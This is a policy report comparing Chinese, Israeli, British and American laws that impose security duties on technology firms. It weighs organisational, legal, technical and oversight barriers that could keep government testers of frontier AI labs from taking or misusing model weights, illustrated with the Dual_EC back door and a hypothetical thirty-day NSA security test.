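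The law gives officials the least control over the direction of development. Forced retraining is the most legally doubtful use of the Defense Production Act, and even a lawful order can't make researchers do good work. Officials can still use the veto to bargain for influence, as they did when Anthropic agreed to work with them on the release of future models. But to decide what those models learn, officials would need the cooperation of the people who train them. Many of those people are foreign nationals whom the June directive barred from using the company's own models.

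## How China, Israel and the United Kingdom oblige technology firms on security

American officials have mostly left lab security to the labs and used their compulsory powers for other purposes, such as keeping Fable away from foreigners. China, Israel and the United Kingdom all have laws that require technology firms to protect themselves. China also makes the companies that must keep foreign spies out help its own spies. Israel and the United Kingdom mostly have separate laws for protection and intelligence access, so they are better evidence on whether a government can impose security without gaining use of the product.

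### China

China's Cybersecurity Law covers practically every AI developer in the country. It applies to anyone who builds, runs, maintains or uses a network in mainland China, and it puts cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET (*Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*). An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI and raised the fines for violations, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

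The law's main tool is the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. A company grades each of its computer systems from 1 to 5 by how much harm would follow if somebody damaged it. Grade 1 means the damage would harm only particular people or firms, and grade 5 means it would do exceptionally grave harm to national security. The company must register systems graded 2 or higher with the police, and an approved assessor must regularly test those graded 3 or higher. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the scheme among the duties that now carry heavier penalties. The police learn how a company's systems work and where they are weak, but the scheme gives them no right to run its AI models.

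Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if their services could influence public opinion. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. The rules are mainly meant to control what models generate, but they also give officials something like a veto over public release, and perhaps a view of some algorithmic secrets.

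China's rules on software flaws are the clearest example of a duty that can serve both protection and spying. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021). A company that discovers a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. It may not share unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists the two-day deadline as current law.

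Officials can use a report to warn other companies that run the same software, but hackers can also use it to break into computers before the maker fixes the flaw. If the maker takes 30 days to release a fix, the state knows about the flaw for at least 28 of them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that China controls several hacker groups that could use the reports immediately, according to B2B Cyber Security. They also traced links from the ministry's database to organisations that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The evidence that hackers use the reports is mostly circumstantial, because outsiders can rarely tell where a hacker learned of a flaw.

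China may penalize a company that reports a flaw to the software's maker before telling the government. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the business hadn't told the ministry promptly. Democracies have reporting rules too. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets an even shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it gives governments far fewer undisclosed flaws that they could use themselves.

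The duty to help intelligence agencies is broader still. Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Other articles let intelligence officers requisition buildings and vehicles and, with approval, enter restricted premises and read files. The law doesn't name the agencies that hold these powers, as the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* points out. Article 7 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily translation, 2023) also obliges every enterprise to guard against and stop espionage.

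Together these laws would allow the Ministry of State Security to help an AI company find foreign spies and then ask the same company for an unreleased model to use in hacking. No public evidence shows that it has done this. The ministry wouldn't need to ask for many of China's best models, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have already published the weights. The duty to assist therefore matters most for unreleased models, customers' data and employees' knowledge.

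That may be one reason why the newest restrictions apply to people. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad (the article also ran in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials decide whom to restrict by how important they think each person is to the country, so a researcher may need permission when a more senior colleague doesn't. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state companies in this way, but rarely people in private firms.

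In September the government extended the approval rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry didn't comment. New public rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

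Travel limits can protect algorithmic secrets better than any data centre could, because they make it harder for foreign companies to hire or question the people who know those secrets. They also give the state power over those people. Bloomberg noted in May that the limits could make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit and might lead ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. If engineers do leave, China could lose some of the knowledge it is trying to keep.

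A Chinese company can sue a government agency over an ordinary fine, but the Data Security Law of 2021 makes national security review decisions final. Chinese judges also work under Party leadership, so a company that thought an intelligence request was unlawful could complain but couldn't expect an independent court to overrule the agency.

### Israel

Since 1998, Israel has given binding security orders to particular organisations under the Knesset's Law for Regulating Security in Public Bodies (*חוק להסדרת הבטחון בגופים ציבוריים, התשנ"ח-1998*). Despite its name, the law also covers private companies. The original schedules list ministries, the central bank, the electricity and water companies, telephone companies and factories that make products for the military. For most of these, security includes protecting information whose exposure could harm the state.

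Each listed organisation must appoint a security officer who reports directly to its head or deputy head. A state official must approve the appointment and can refuse for reasons of public safety or national security. The police or Shin Bet, the internal security service, then send the organisation professional instructions, which it must follow. Police officers may enter at any time to check that it is complying. The organisation can ask a senior official in the police or Shin Bet to reconsider an instruction, and has 30 days to appeal that decision to a District Court. It must keep following the instruction in the meantime unless the court orders otherwise.

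In 2002 the Israeli government gave Shin Bet the job of instructing organisations with essential computer systems, according to the State Comptroller of Israel (2019). The National Cyber Directorate, a civilian body under the prime minister, now shares that job. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2024* (2024) says both can issue binding cybersecurity directives to companies that run critical infrastructure.

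Malmab, the defence ministry's security directorate, supervises defence firms instead of Shin Bet, under a provision of the 1998 law that lets the prime minister transfer oversight with the defence minister's consent. The defence minister decides which firms are covered and doesn't have to publish the list, although each firm learns that it is included. An AI developer that supplied the Israeli military could therefore be under binding orders without its other customers knowing.

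The defence ministry is also these firms' main Israeli customer, and it licenses their exports under a 2007 law. NSO Group, the company behind the spyware Pegasus, needed the ministry's permission for each foreign sale. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israeli governments had used such permissions to win diplomatic support from other countries. Export licensing thus gave officials a large say in who could use a private company's software, and they would have had that say even if they had never told NSO how to protect its computers.

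Israel has been trying to pass a general cybersecurity law for more than ten years. A 2018 version drew fierce criticism, and the Israel Internet Association complained that it would create a new intelligence agency with very broad powers, according to Globes' *קנס של עד 640 אלף שקל לארגון חיוני*. During the recent wars, emergency regulations required cloud and digital service providers to report significant attacks, and let the Cyber Directorate and Shin Bet demand documents and data after an actual or suspected major attack, according to CTech.

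The government published a new cyber defence bill in May 2026 (Knesset, *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו-2026*, 2026). Its explanatory notes say that many Israeli organisations spend too little on security because they don't take the full risk into account, much as Aschenbrenner says of AI labs. Under the bill, ministries would supervise essential organisations in their own sectors, with the Cyber Directorate guiding them. Defence firms would stay under the 1998 law. i24NEWS's *Israel adopts a cybersecurity law in its first reading* reported that the Knesset passed the bill unanimously on its first reading in June and sent it to committee. The bill needed two more readings to become law.

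Under the bill, if an organisation failed to respond properly to a severe attack, officials could have its computers scanned, blocked or disconnected, or have computer material connected with the attack copied. If hackers had reached an Israeli lab's weights, officials might argue that the weights were connected with the attack, and the state could then use a power meant for stopping hackers to get a copy of the model. Refusing an order to contain a severe attack could bring up to two years in prison under the January draft, according to Globes.

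Neither the 1998 law as the Knesset first passed it nor the definitions in the 2026 bill have a category for AI developers, but the bill could cover a lab in other ways. Its definition of digital services includes software development for others and most software sold over the internet, except by companies with Israeli sales of 5 million shekels a year or less. The bill also puts special emphasis on information whose theft could seriously harm national security, and the weights of a dangerous model would fit that description well.

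### The United Kingdom

Britain starts with advice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes guidance, warns companies and helps them respond to serious attacks, but it can't fine anyone for ignoring its advice. The government's January 2025 code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI is also voluntary.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires UK telecoms companies to identify risks to their networks, reduce them and prepare for attacks. Ministers set detailed requirements in regulations, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces them. Ofcom can demand information, order tests, enter premises and fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. Companies can appeal against its decisions to the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

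The Act also lets ministers restrict suppliers they consider a national security risk. In October 2022 they ordered telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The order was expensive for the companies, but it didn't give the government any use of the networks.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is more relevant to AI labs. Anyone buying more than a quarter of a company in one of 17 sensitive areas needs the government's approval first. AI is one of them, although the original definition covered only certain uses, such as identifying people, advanced robotics and cybersecurity. Ministers can also examine other deals, including sales or licences of source code and algorithms. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its image-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

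Ministers can block a deal, undo it or attach conditions, and their orders can appoint someone to run or supervise particular activities. These powers would give officials considerable say in how a lab worked, but only if the lab made a deal that triggered the Act. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, too early for the Act to apply. Companies can challenge an order in the High Court, but judges give ministers a lot of discretion. In 2024 the court upheld an order requiring LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian billionaires, to sell a small British broadband provider.

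The newest measure is the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It would update rules from 2018 that cover services such as power, water and health care. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*, the businesses it would add include data centres, critical suppliers and companies that manage other firms' IT. As introduced, the bill would require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Ministers could also give regulated companies binding directions to protect national security.

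The bill had passed the House of Commons by late June 2026, and its committee stage in the House of Lords was due to start on 1 September, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). According to the same website, the bill would probably become law late in the year, with most of the new duties starting around 2028.

No British law imposes security duties on a company just because it develops frontier models. London-based Google DeepMind has to follow general laws such as those on personal data, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement. The new bill could cover a lab's large data centre in Britain. It might also cover the sale of access to a model, because the rules include cloud computing services (Comms Council UK, 2026), though it's unclear whether a chatbot counts as one. The bill is mainly meant to keep essential services running, and stealing a copy of a model's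 weights doesn't interrupt any service. Israel's focus on information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands suits AI labs better.

### The four questions compared

| Law | Which firms | Who gives orders | What access the state gains | Who can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, security and AI rules | Nearly all firms with networks, with extra duties for public AI services | Police, internet regulator, industry ministry | Inspections, details of algorithms, unpublished software flaws | Courts under Party leadership, but not for national security reviews |
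| China, intelligence law | Every organisation and citizen | Intelligence agencies | Help with spying, files, premises | No independent body |
| Israel, 1998 law | Listed bodies and defence firms | Police, Shin Bet, Cyber Directorate, defence ministry | Inspections and approval of the security officer | A senior official, then a District Court |
| Israel, 2026 bill | Essential organisations, digital and storage providers | Sector ministries and the Cyber Directorate | Incident reports, and data or direct action in a severe attack | Israeli courts |
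| UK, telecoms law | Public telecoms companies | Ofcom and ministers | Information, tests, site visits | Competition Appeal Tribunal or High Court |
| UK, investment law | Firms making sensitive deals | Ministers | Details of the deal and whatever the conditions require | High Court |
| UK, 2025 bill | Essential services, data centres, cloud and IT providers | Sector regulators and ministers | Incident reports and inspections | A tribunal or the High Court |

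### Security duties without state use

British telecoms law is good evidence that a state can impose strict security on companies without gaining rights over their product. Ofcom can inspect a phone company's network and penalise the company for weak defences, but the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 doesn't let anyone listen to calls. Phone networks are a better test of this than power stations because intelligence agencies badly want what the networks carry.

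However, the British state does get access to phone networks under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets ministers order communications companies to maintain the means of giving access to messages if an independent judicial commissioner approves. In early 2025 the government reportedly used the Act to demand access to data that Apple's customers had encrypted. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal. A government can therefore still use a company's product when separate laws cover protecting it and using it. But officials have to make a separate case to a different reviewer, and the company can contest their demand without giving up its security arrangements.

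Israel's security agency, Shin Bet, told companies how to protect essential computer systems, and under another law it also collected phone companies' records to fight terrorism. In March 2020 the government let it use those records to trace people who had been near COVID-19 patients. Israel's High Court ruled about six weeks later that the tracking couldn't continue without a new law, and the Knesset passed one that July. The ruling forced the government to defend the new use in public but didn't end it. An AI lab that gave an agency a copy of its model only for security testing would have good reason to fear that the government would later allow other uses.

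A phone tap also gives much narrower access than a copy of a model. Officials can tap one suspect's line without tapping the rest of the network, whereas anyone with the weights can use all of a model's abilities for any purpose. A British-style law for AI labs would have to let inspectors check how a company protects its weights without letting them take a copy, a problem Ofcom has never had to solve because inspectors can't take a phone network away with them.

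China's laws are weaker evidence of what would happen in America than their wording suggests. American agencies can also make companies hand over records and keep quiet about it, sometimes under secret court orders. But an American company can challenge a demand before judges who don't answer to the president, and Anthropic won much of its case in California that way. The duty to assist is harder to resist in China mainly because no independent body can rule that the intelligence services have asked for too much.

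The British and Israeli governments usually control a majority in parliament, so they can pass a security law fairly quickly, and change it almost as quickly if they decide they also want to use the technology it protects. A US president has less control over Congress. A US law under which the government protected AI labs without gaining the use of their technology would therefore be difficult to pass, but also difficult for a later president to repeal.

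Neither Britain nor Israel has applied its security duties to a company because it builds frontier AI. Their laws show that ministers can leave phone and power companies in charge of their own systems for years. If one of those companies built the world's best hacking tool, ministers would have a much stronger reason to change the law.

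## Separating those who protect an AI system from those who use it

The NSA defends American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has its own uses for a powerful model when a lab asks it for security help. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* reported that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos offensively, although Anthropic was offering the model for defence. This may not have broken any agreement, since Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. But it shows why a lab might want to separate the officials who protect its model from those who want to use it.

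Such a barrier can take four forms. Organisational barriers put protection and use in separate agencies or units. Legal barriers forbid officials to use what they learn while protecting a lab for anything other than that protection. Technical barriers prevent the protectors from accessing the weights or the keys that decrypt them. Institutional barriers rely on outsiders, such as judges and inspectors, to catch and stop misuse.

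### The NSA's two missions

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, President Obama asked five former officials and law professors to review American surveillance. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), recommended turning the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency. It also recommended that different people run the NSA and Cyber Command.

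Clarke and colleagues were mainly concerned about a conflict of interest. NSA hackers who have found a way into software may not want anyone to fix it. During the Cold War the two sides mostly used separate equipment, so the American military could quietly repair its own. Now everyone uses the same software, and a fix that reaches every American user also reaches the NSA's targets. They added that senior managers are more likely to notice new intelligence from a successful break-in than steady defensive work. Officials testing an AI lab's security would have a similar conflict if they found a way to reach the model's weights and their colleagues wanted the model.

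Defenders learn a great deal from attacking systems, so the group thought specialists in attack and defense should keep working together after a split. It would have preferred to send the defenders to the Department of Homeland Security, but it expected Congress to resist, so it proposed a new agency inside the Pentagon. That compromise would be awkward for an AI lab because the Pentagon is a major customer for AI models.

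Before the President's Review Group had finished its report, the White House announced that one officer would keep running both the NSA and Cyber Command, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016). The group had advised separating the NSA's spying and defensive directorates, but in February 2016 the NSA announced that it would merge them. Its director, Michael Rogers, had complained about "walls of granite" between the two, Fortune (2016) reported. The plan moved roughly 3,000 defensive staff into a new Directorate of Operations, according to MeriTalk's *The Situation Report*.

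Ross Schulman predicted in Just Security that the NSA's defensive directorate would "effectively cease to exist". Hennessey (2016) disputed this in *Good Defense is Good Offense*. FCW's *Official* (2016) reported that an NSA official insisted companies could still trust the agency's advice. The political scientist Henry Farrell argued in *The NSA is massively reorganizing itself. That’s going to hurt its credibility* that the merger made sense from inside the agency but would damage its reputation outside. A company can't tell whether an NSA engineer who recommends a setting is thinking about defence or spying, so its trust has to depend partly on whom the engineer works for.

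The agency has reorganised twice more since then. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate, and in September 2026 its director, General Rudd, gave it 30 days to replace its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which helps defence companies. A lab can't rely on the agency's internal boundaries to last the life of a data centre if a director can redraw them in a month.

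*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June memo on AI and national security directs agencies both to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. If different agencies handled those tasks, more people would have to cooperate in any misuse, but all of them would still answer to the president.

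### The Dual_EC back door

The best-known failure of the NSA's double role involved Dual_EC, a random number generator that the agency had promoted. NIST, which writes security standards for civilian agencies, approved it as a standard in 2006. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can decrypt messages, as Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains.

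The Dual_EC standard fixed two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point on the curve by a whole number, but can't feasibly work backwards from the result to find the number. At each step, Dual_EC multiplies Q by a secret number r and releases most of the result as its random output. It multiplies P by the same r to get its next secret.

Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number d such that P = dQ. They could take the output, rQ, and multiply it by d:

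d × rQ = r × dQ = rP

That is the generator's next secret, and they could use it to calculate every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each result, but an attacker can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this weakness in 2007. NIST still issued 73 certificates for products using Dual_EC between July 2008 and March 2014, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014). In September 2013, news reports based on Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had planted the back door. Outsiders can prove that the design allowed for a back door, but not that the NSA has d, because nobody has published it.

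NIST's outside advisers found that it had adopted a weak random number generator because it trusted the NSA too much and had too little expertise of its own, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. NIST withdrew the generator. It also promised to publish comments on draft standards and keep better records of how it writes them (NIST, 2015). But federal law still directs NIST to consult the NSA.

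This history matters for AI because NIST is now drafting security guidance for AI data centres, and IAPS wants the NSA to help write the standard. The NSA's knowledge would be useful, but NIST and the labs would need enough experts of their own to question every number the agency supplied.

An intruder can also take over someone else's back door. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used a version of Dual_EC, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, which probably let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. If an agency kept a secret way into an AI lab, a foreign service might find it and use it too.

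### Britain's defenders inside GCHQ

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a similar conflict because it belongs to GCHQ, which spies on foreign communications. GCHQ (2018) published the "Equities Process" that British intelligence uses to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying. Officials may keep a flaw only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit". Technical experts from the centre take part in these decisions, and GCHQ asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees its use of surveillance powers, to check the process, according to Tech Monitor.

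Critics say the centre can't properly warn software makers about flaws if it is also keeping some secret for its parent agency. Ian Levy, then the centre's technical director, replied that British spies would look for flaws whether or not the centre was part of the agency. If it were independent, he argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, it would see fewer of those flaws and have less say in what happened to them. This is a good reason to include defenders in decisions about flaws, but it doesn't justify having them work for the spies' boss.

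The centre's rule for flaws that outsiders report is a better model for AI labs. Townsend notes that these flaws are exempt from the Equities Process and that the centre will disclose them. The rule depends only on where the information came from, so officials don't weigh how useful a flaw might be for spying. A government could apply the same rule to security tests, so that the testers told the lab about every flaw they found. Outsiders would still struggle to check compliance, since GCHQ doesn't publish a list of the flaws it keeps.

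AI may find more flaws than such systems can review case by case. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, argues in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that the number of AI-discovered flaws will force changes in the American process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. A panel that spends an hour on each flaw can judge about 40 in a working week. If a model found 1,000 a week, officials would need a simple rule for most of them.

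The Equities Process covers flaws in software, not access to AI models. Britain mostly tests models through the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry rather than GCHQ. This keeps model testing further from intelligence agencies than in the United States, where the NSA helps run the classified reviews.

### Legal limits on what officials may do

The 2015 information-sharing Act limits how agencies may use companies' reports, but it gives a company no right to sue an agency that breaks the limits. Agencies apply their own procedures, and inspectors general review the results for Congress every two years. Officials wouldn't need to override the Act in an emergency, because it already lets agencies use the reports to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm. If Congress let the Act expire, the limits would still apply to information companies had already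 shared. But the Act covers information about cyberattacks, so it would do little to stop officials from using an AI model.

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme protects a wider range of material. Under a 2002 law, a company can voluntarily send the government details of its weak points and ask it to protect them. CISA, which runs the programme, checks and marks the material. Once it has done so, officials may not release the material under public-records laws, use it to regulate the company, or use it in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison.

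That penalty gives individual officials a strong reason to be careful. But the law explicitly creates no private right to sue, so companies depend on the Justice Department to bring charges. The government may also use the material in criminal investigations, and it may get the same facts another way. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the programme had received only a few hundred submissions and still had to convince companies that it would protect their information. It's unclear whether the programme would cover a frontier data centre, or what testers saw for themselves rather than received from the lab.

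Laws like these are weakest in a crisis. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the duration of the war, and the Census Bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The public didn't learn of it until December 2005. The Justice Department didn't prosecute the officials responsible, and in 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped. A lab should therefore expect such a law to restrain officials in ordinary times, but not to be enough by itself if a president considers the model vital.

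### Testing defences without touching the model

A lab can make some misuse much harder by never giving testers the real weights. It can instead have them try to steal a dummy file of random numbers, the same size and format as the real weights and stored behind identical defences. The rules should count the theft of a quarter of the dummy as a success, because real weights can still work after compression to a quarter of their size.

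American nuclear sites run similar tests, in which mock attackers pretend to steal material or sabotage equipment. These tests can give misleading results. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in 2004 that two guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a test the previous year. At an AI lab, a test with dummy weights would also miss some weaknesses, such as the habits of researchers who work with the real model every day. Testers who reached the dummy weights would also know a way to reach the real ones unless the lab fixed the weakness they had used.

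The lab can also encrypt the real weights and keep the keys, even if officials have access to the machines. Remote attestation, the signed proof that confidential-computing chips produce, lets the lab release a key only to software it has approved:

1. As the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The lab's key server sends the chip a new random number, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
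3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key that only that chip holds and that its maker has certified.
4. The server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with its approved list and releases the decryption key if they match.

If an official replaced the approved program with one that kept no records of its use, the weights on the machine would be unreadable. Apple has used this technique for its AI servers since 2024. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has published for outside researchers to inspect.

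Attestation shows which program is running, but not what it is being used for. A model running under approved software will answer a spy the same way it answers a defender, unless the software also checks who is asking and why. The proof also depends on the security of the chip. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract signing keys from some Intel and AMD server processors and forge the proofs. An agency with custody of a data centre would have that access, so attestation protects a lab much better when the machines are in the lab's own building.

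Splitting a key between several holders can prevent any one of them from using it alone, but it offers less protection if they all answer to the same person. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that would let the government listen in with legal authorisation. NIST would hold one half of each chip's key and the Treasury the other, so officials who answered to the president would hold both halves. A lab could avoid that mistake by keeping one half and giving the other to a private auditor.

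Government policy may conflict with such controls. A lab that holds the only key can switch off the government's copy of its model, and the June memo is meant to prevent this for AI systems that American forces depend on. The Pentagon would therefore probably refuse this arrangement for models it had bought. It has less reason to refuse it for a security test, since no military operation depends on the machines being tested.

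An agency can sometimes get what it needs without taking a copy of anything. Clarke and colleagues wanted phone companies or another private body to hold Americans' call records, and the NSA to request particular records when it could justify doing so. Congress adopted much of this in 2015 and required a court to approve the requests. Three years later the NSA deleted all the records it had received under the new system, because some companies had mistakenly sent records it had no right to have. It could do this because it had received only a limited set. If a lab let agencies send questions to a model on its own machines, a mistake might expose some answers but not the weights.

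### Inspectors, judges and legislators

Inspectors general can demand documents and interview staff inside their agencies. An inspector who depends on the president can catch officials who disobey him, but has trouble stopping those who are following his orders. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't order anyone reinstated. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January, which left the independent agency without enough members to work normally on its reviews of counterterrorism programmes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had written the critical report on Microsoft, lost all its members while it was investigating Salt Typhoon.

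Judges are harder to remove, but they depend on what officials tell them. In 2009 the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance learned from the government that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules on phone records since 2006. The agency was automatically checking nearly 18,000 phone numbers against new records, and only about one in ten had met the required standard. The court then demanded tighter controls, but it might not have found out about the violations for years if the government had kept quiet.

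Congress may soon become a more active check. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They plan to investigate AI companies and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, and from January they can issue subpoenas and withhold funding. But they would struggle to pass a new barrier that the president opposed, because overriding a veto would take 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. This check could also weaken after the next election, since a president's own party is less willing to investigate him than the opposition is.

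A time limit restricts a power even if nobody discovers misuse. Clarke and colleagues supported an emergency power that would let the NSA keep tracking a known terrorism suspect who entered the United States. A proposed bill would let the NSA director authorize this for up to 72 hours. Officials could act immediately but would soon have to justify their actions to someone else.

The same limit could apply to emergency use of an AI model, but only if officials couldn't copy the weights. Over a fast connection they could copy a model within hours, and the copy would still work after the 72 hours ended. Expiry dates can also remove legal protection from the wrong people, as happened to companies when the 2015 Act temporarily lapsed. It makes more sense for officials' access to expire automatically and for limits on that access to be permanent.

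### A thirty-day test

A lab and an agency could combine these barriers in a security test. Suppose the NSA spends 30 days attacking one secure enclave in a lab's data centre. The lab first replaces the model weights in the enclave with a one-terabyte dummy file. It keeps the real weights encrypted in another building, with the keys on a server that the testers may not touch. The NSA assigns only defensive staff, who agree not to do offensive work for a year afterwards, and promises to report every flaw it finds. An auditor from the Government Accountability Office receives a live copy of the activity logs.

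| Stage | What the testers see | What they could keep | Who might notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–5: briefing | Building plans, network maps, suppliers, staff with access | Copies of all of these | Probably nobody |
| Days 6–20: attacks | Flaws, passwords, employees' habits, perhaps research code | Unreported flaws and hidden access | The lab or the auditor, if the testers leave traces |
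| Days 21–25: attempted theft | Limits on outgoing data and gaps in monitoring | A proven way out of the network | The lab, by comparing its records with the testers' |
| Days 26–30: repairs | The final report and planned fixes | Copies of the report | The auditor, if officials store copies where it can look |

The testers could learn a lot about the lab without getting its model. Even if they accidentally broke into the building with the real weights, RAND's suggested cap on outgoing data would limit them to at most a fifth of a compressed copy. The cap wouldn't protect training methods, so the lab should also keep research code out of the enclave.

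Suppose on day 15 the president orders the NSA to get the real model. The organisational barrier would fail first, because the agency could move the testers to its hacking unit or give that unit their notes the same day. The agreement and the secrecy laws would still forbid this, but the Justice Department, which would enforce them, also answers to the president. He couldn't dismiss the auditor, who works for Congress, but his officials could revoke the auditor's security clearance and end the live logs.

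The government would take longer to get the keys, because the NSA wouldn't have them. Officials could order the lab to hand them over, which would give the lab a chance to go to court and perhaps to tell the public. They could send people to seize the machines, but would then need either the keys or a way to defeat the encryption. Or they could secretly break into the key server using what they had learned in the test. The last option is the most dangerous for the lab, because judges and journalists might never hear about it.

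The lab can reduce that danger by changing its keys and passwords as soon as the test ends or the logs stop, and by hiring a private team to look for flaws that the NSA didn't report. Suppose, with invented figures, that the NSA kept back two independent flaws, each with a 30% chance of giving it access to the real weights. The chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the private team had a 50% chance of finding and closing each flaw, each would have a 15% chance of still being open and working, and the total would fall to 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. If these ordinary testers found a serious unreported flaw within a few days, the lab could also infer that the NSA had probably found it too.
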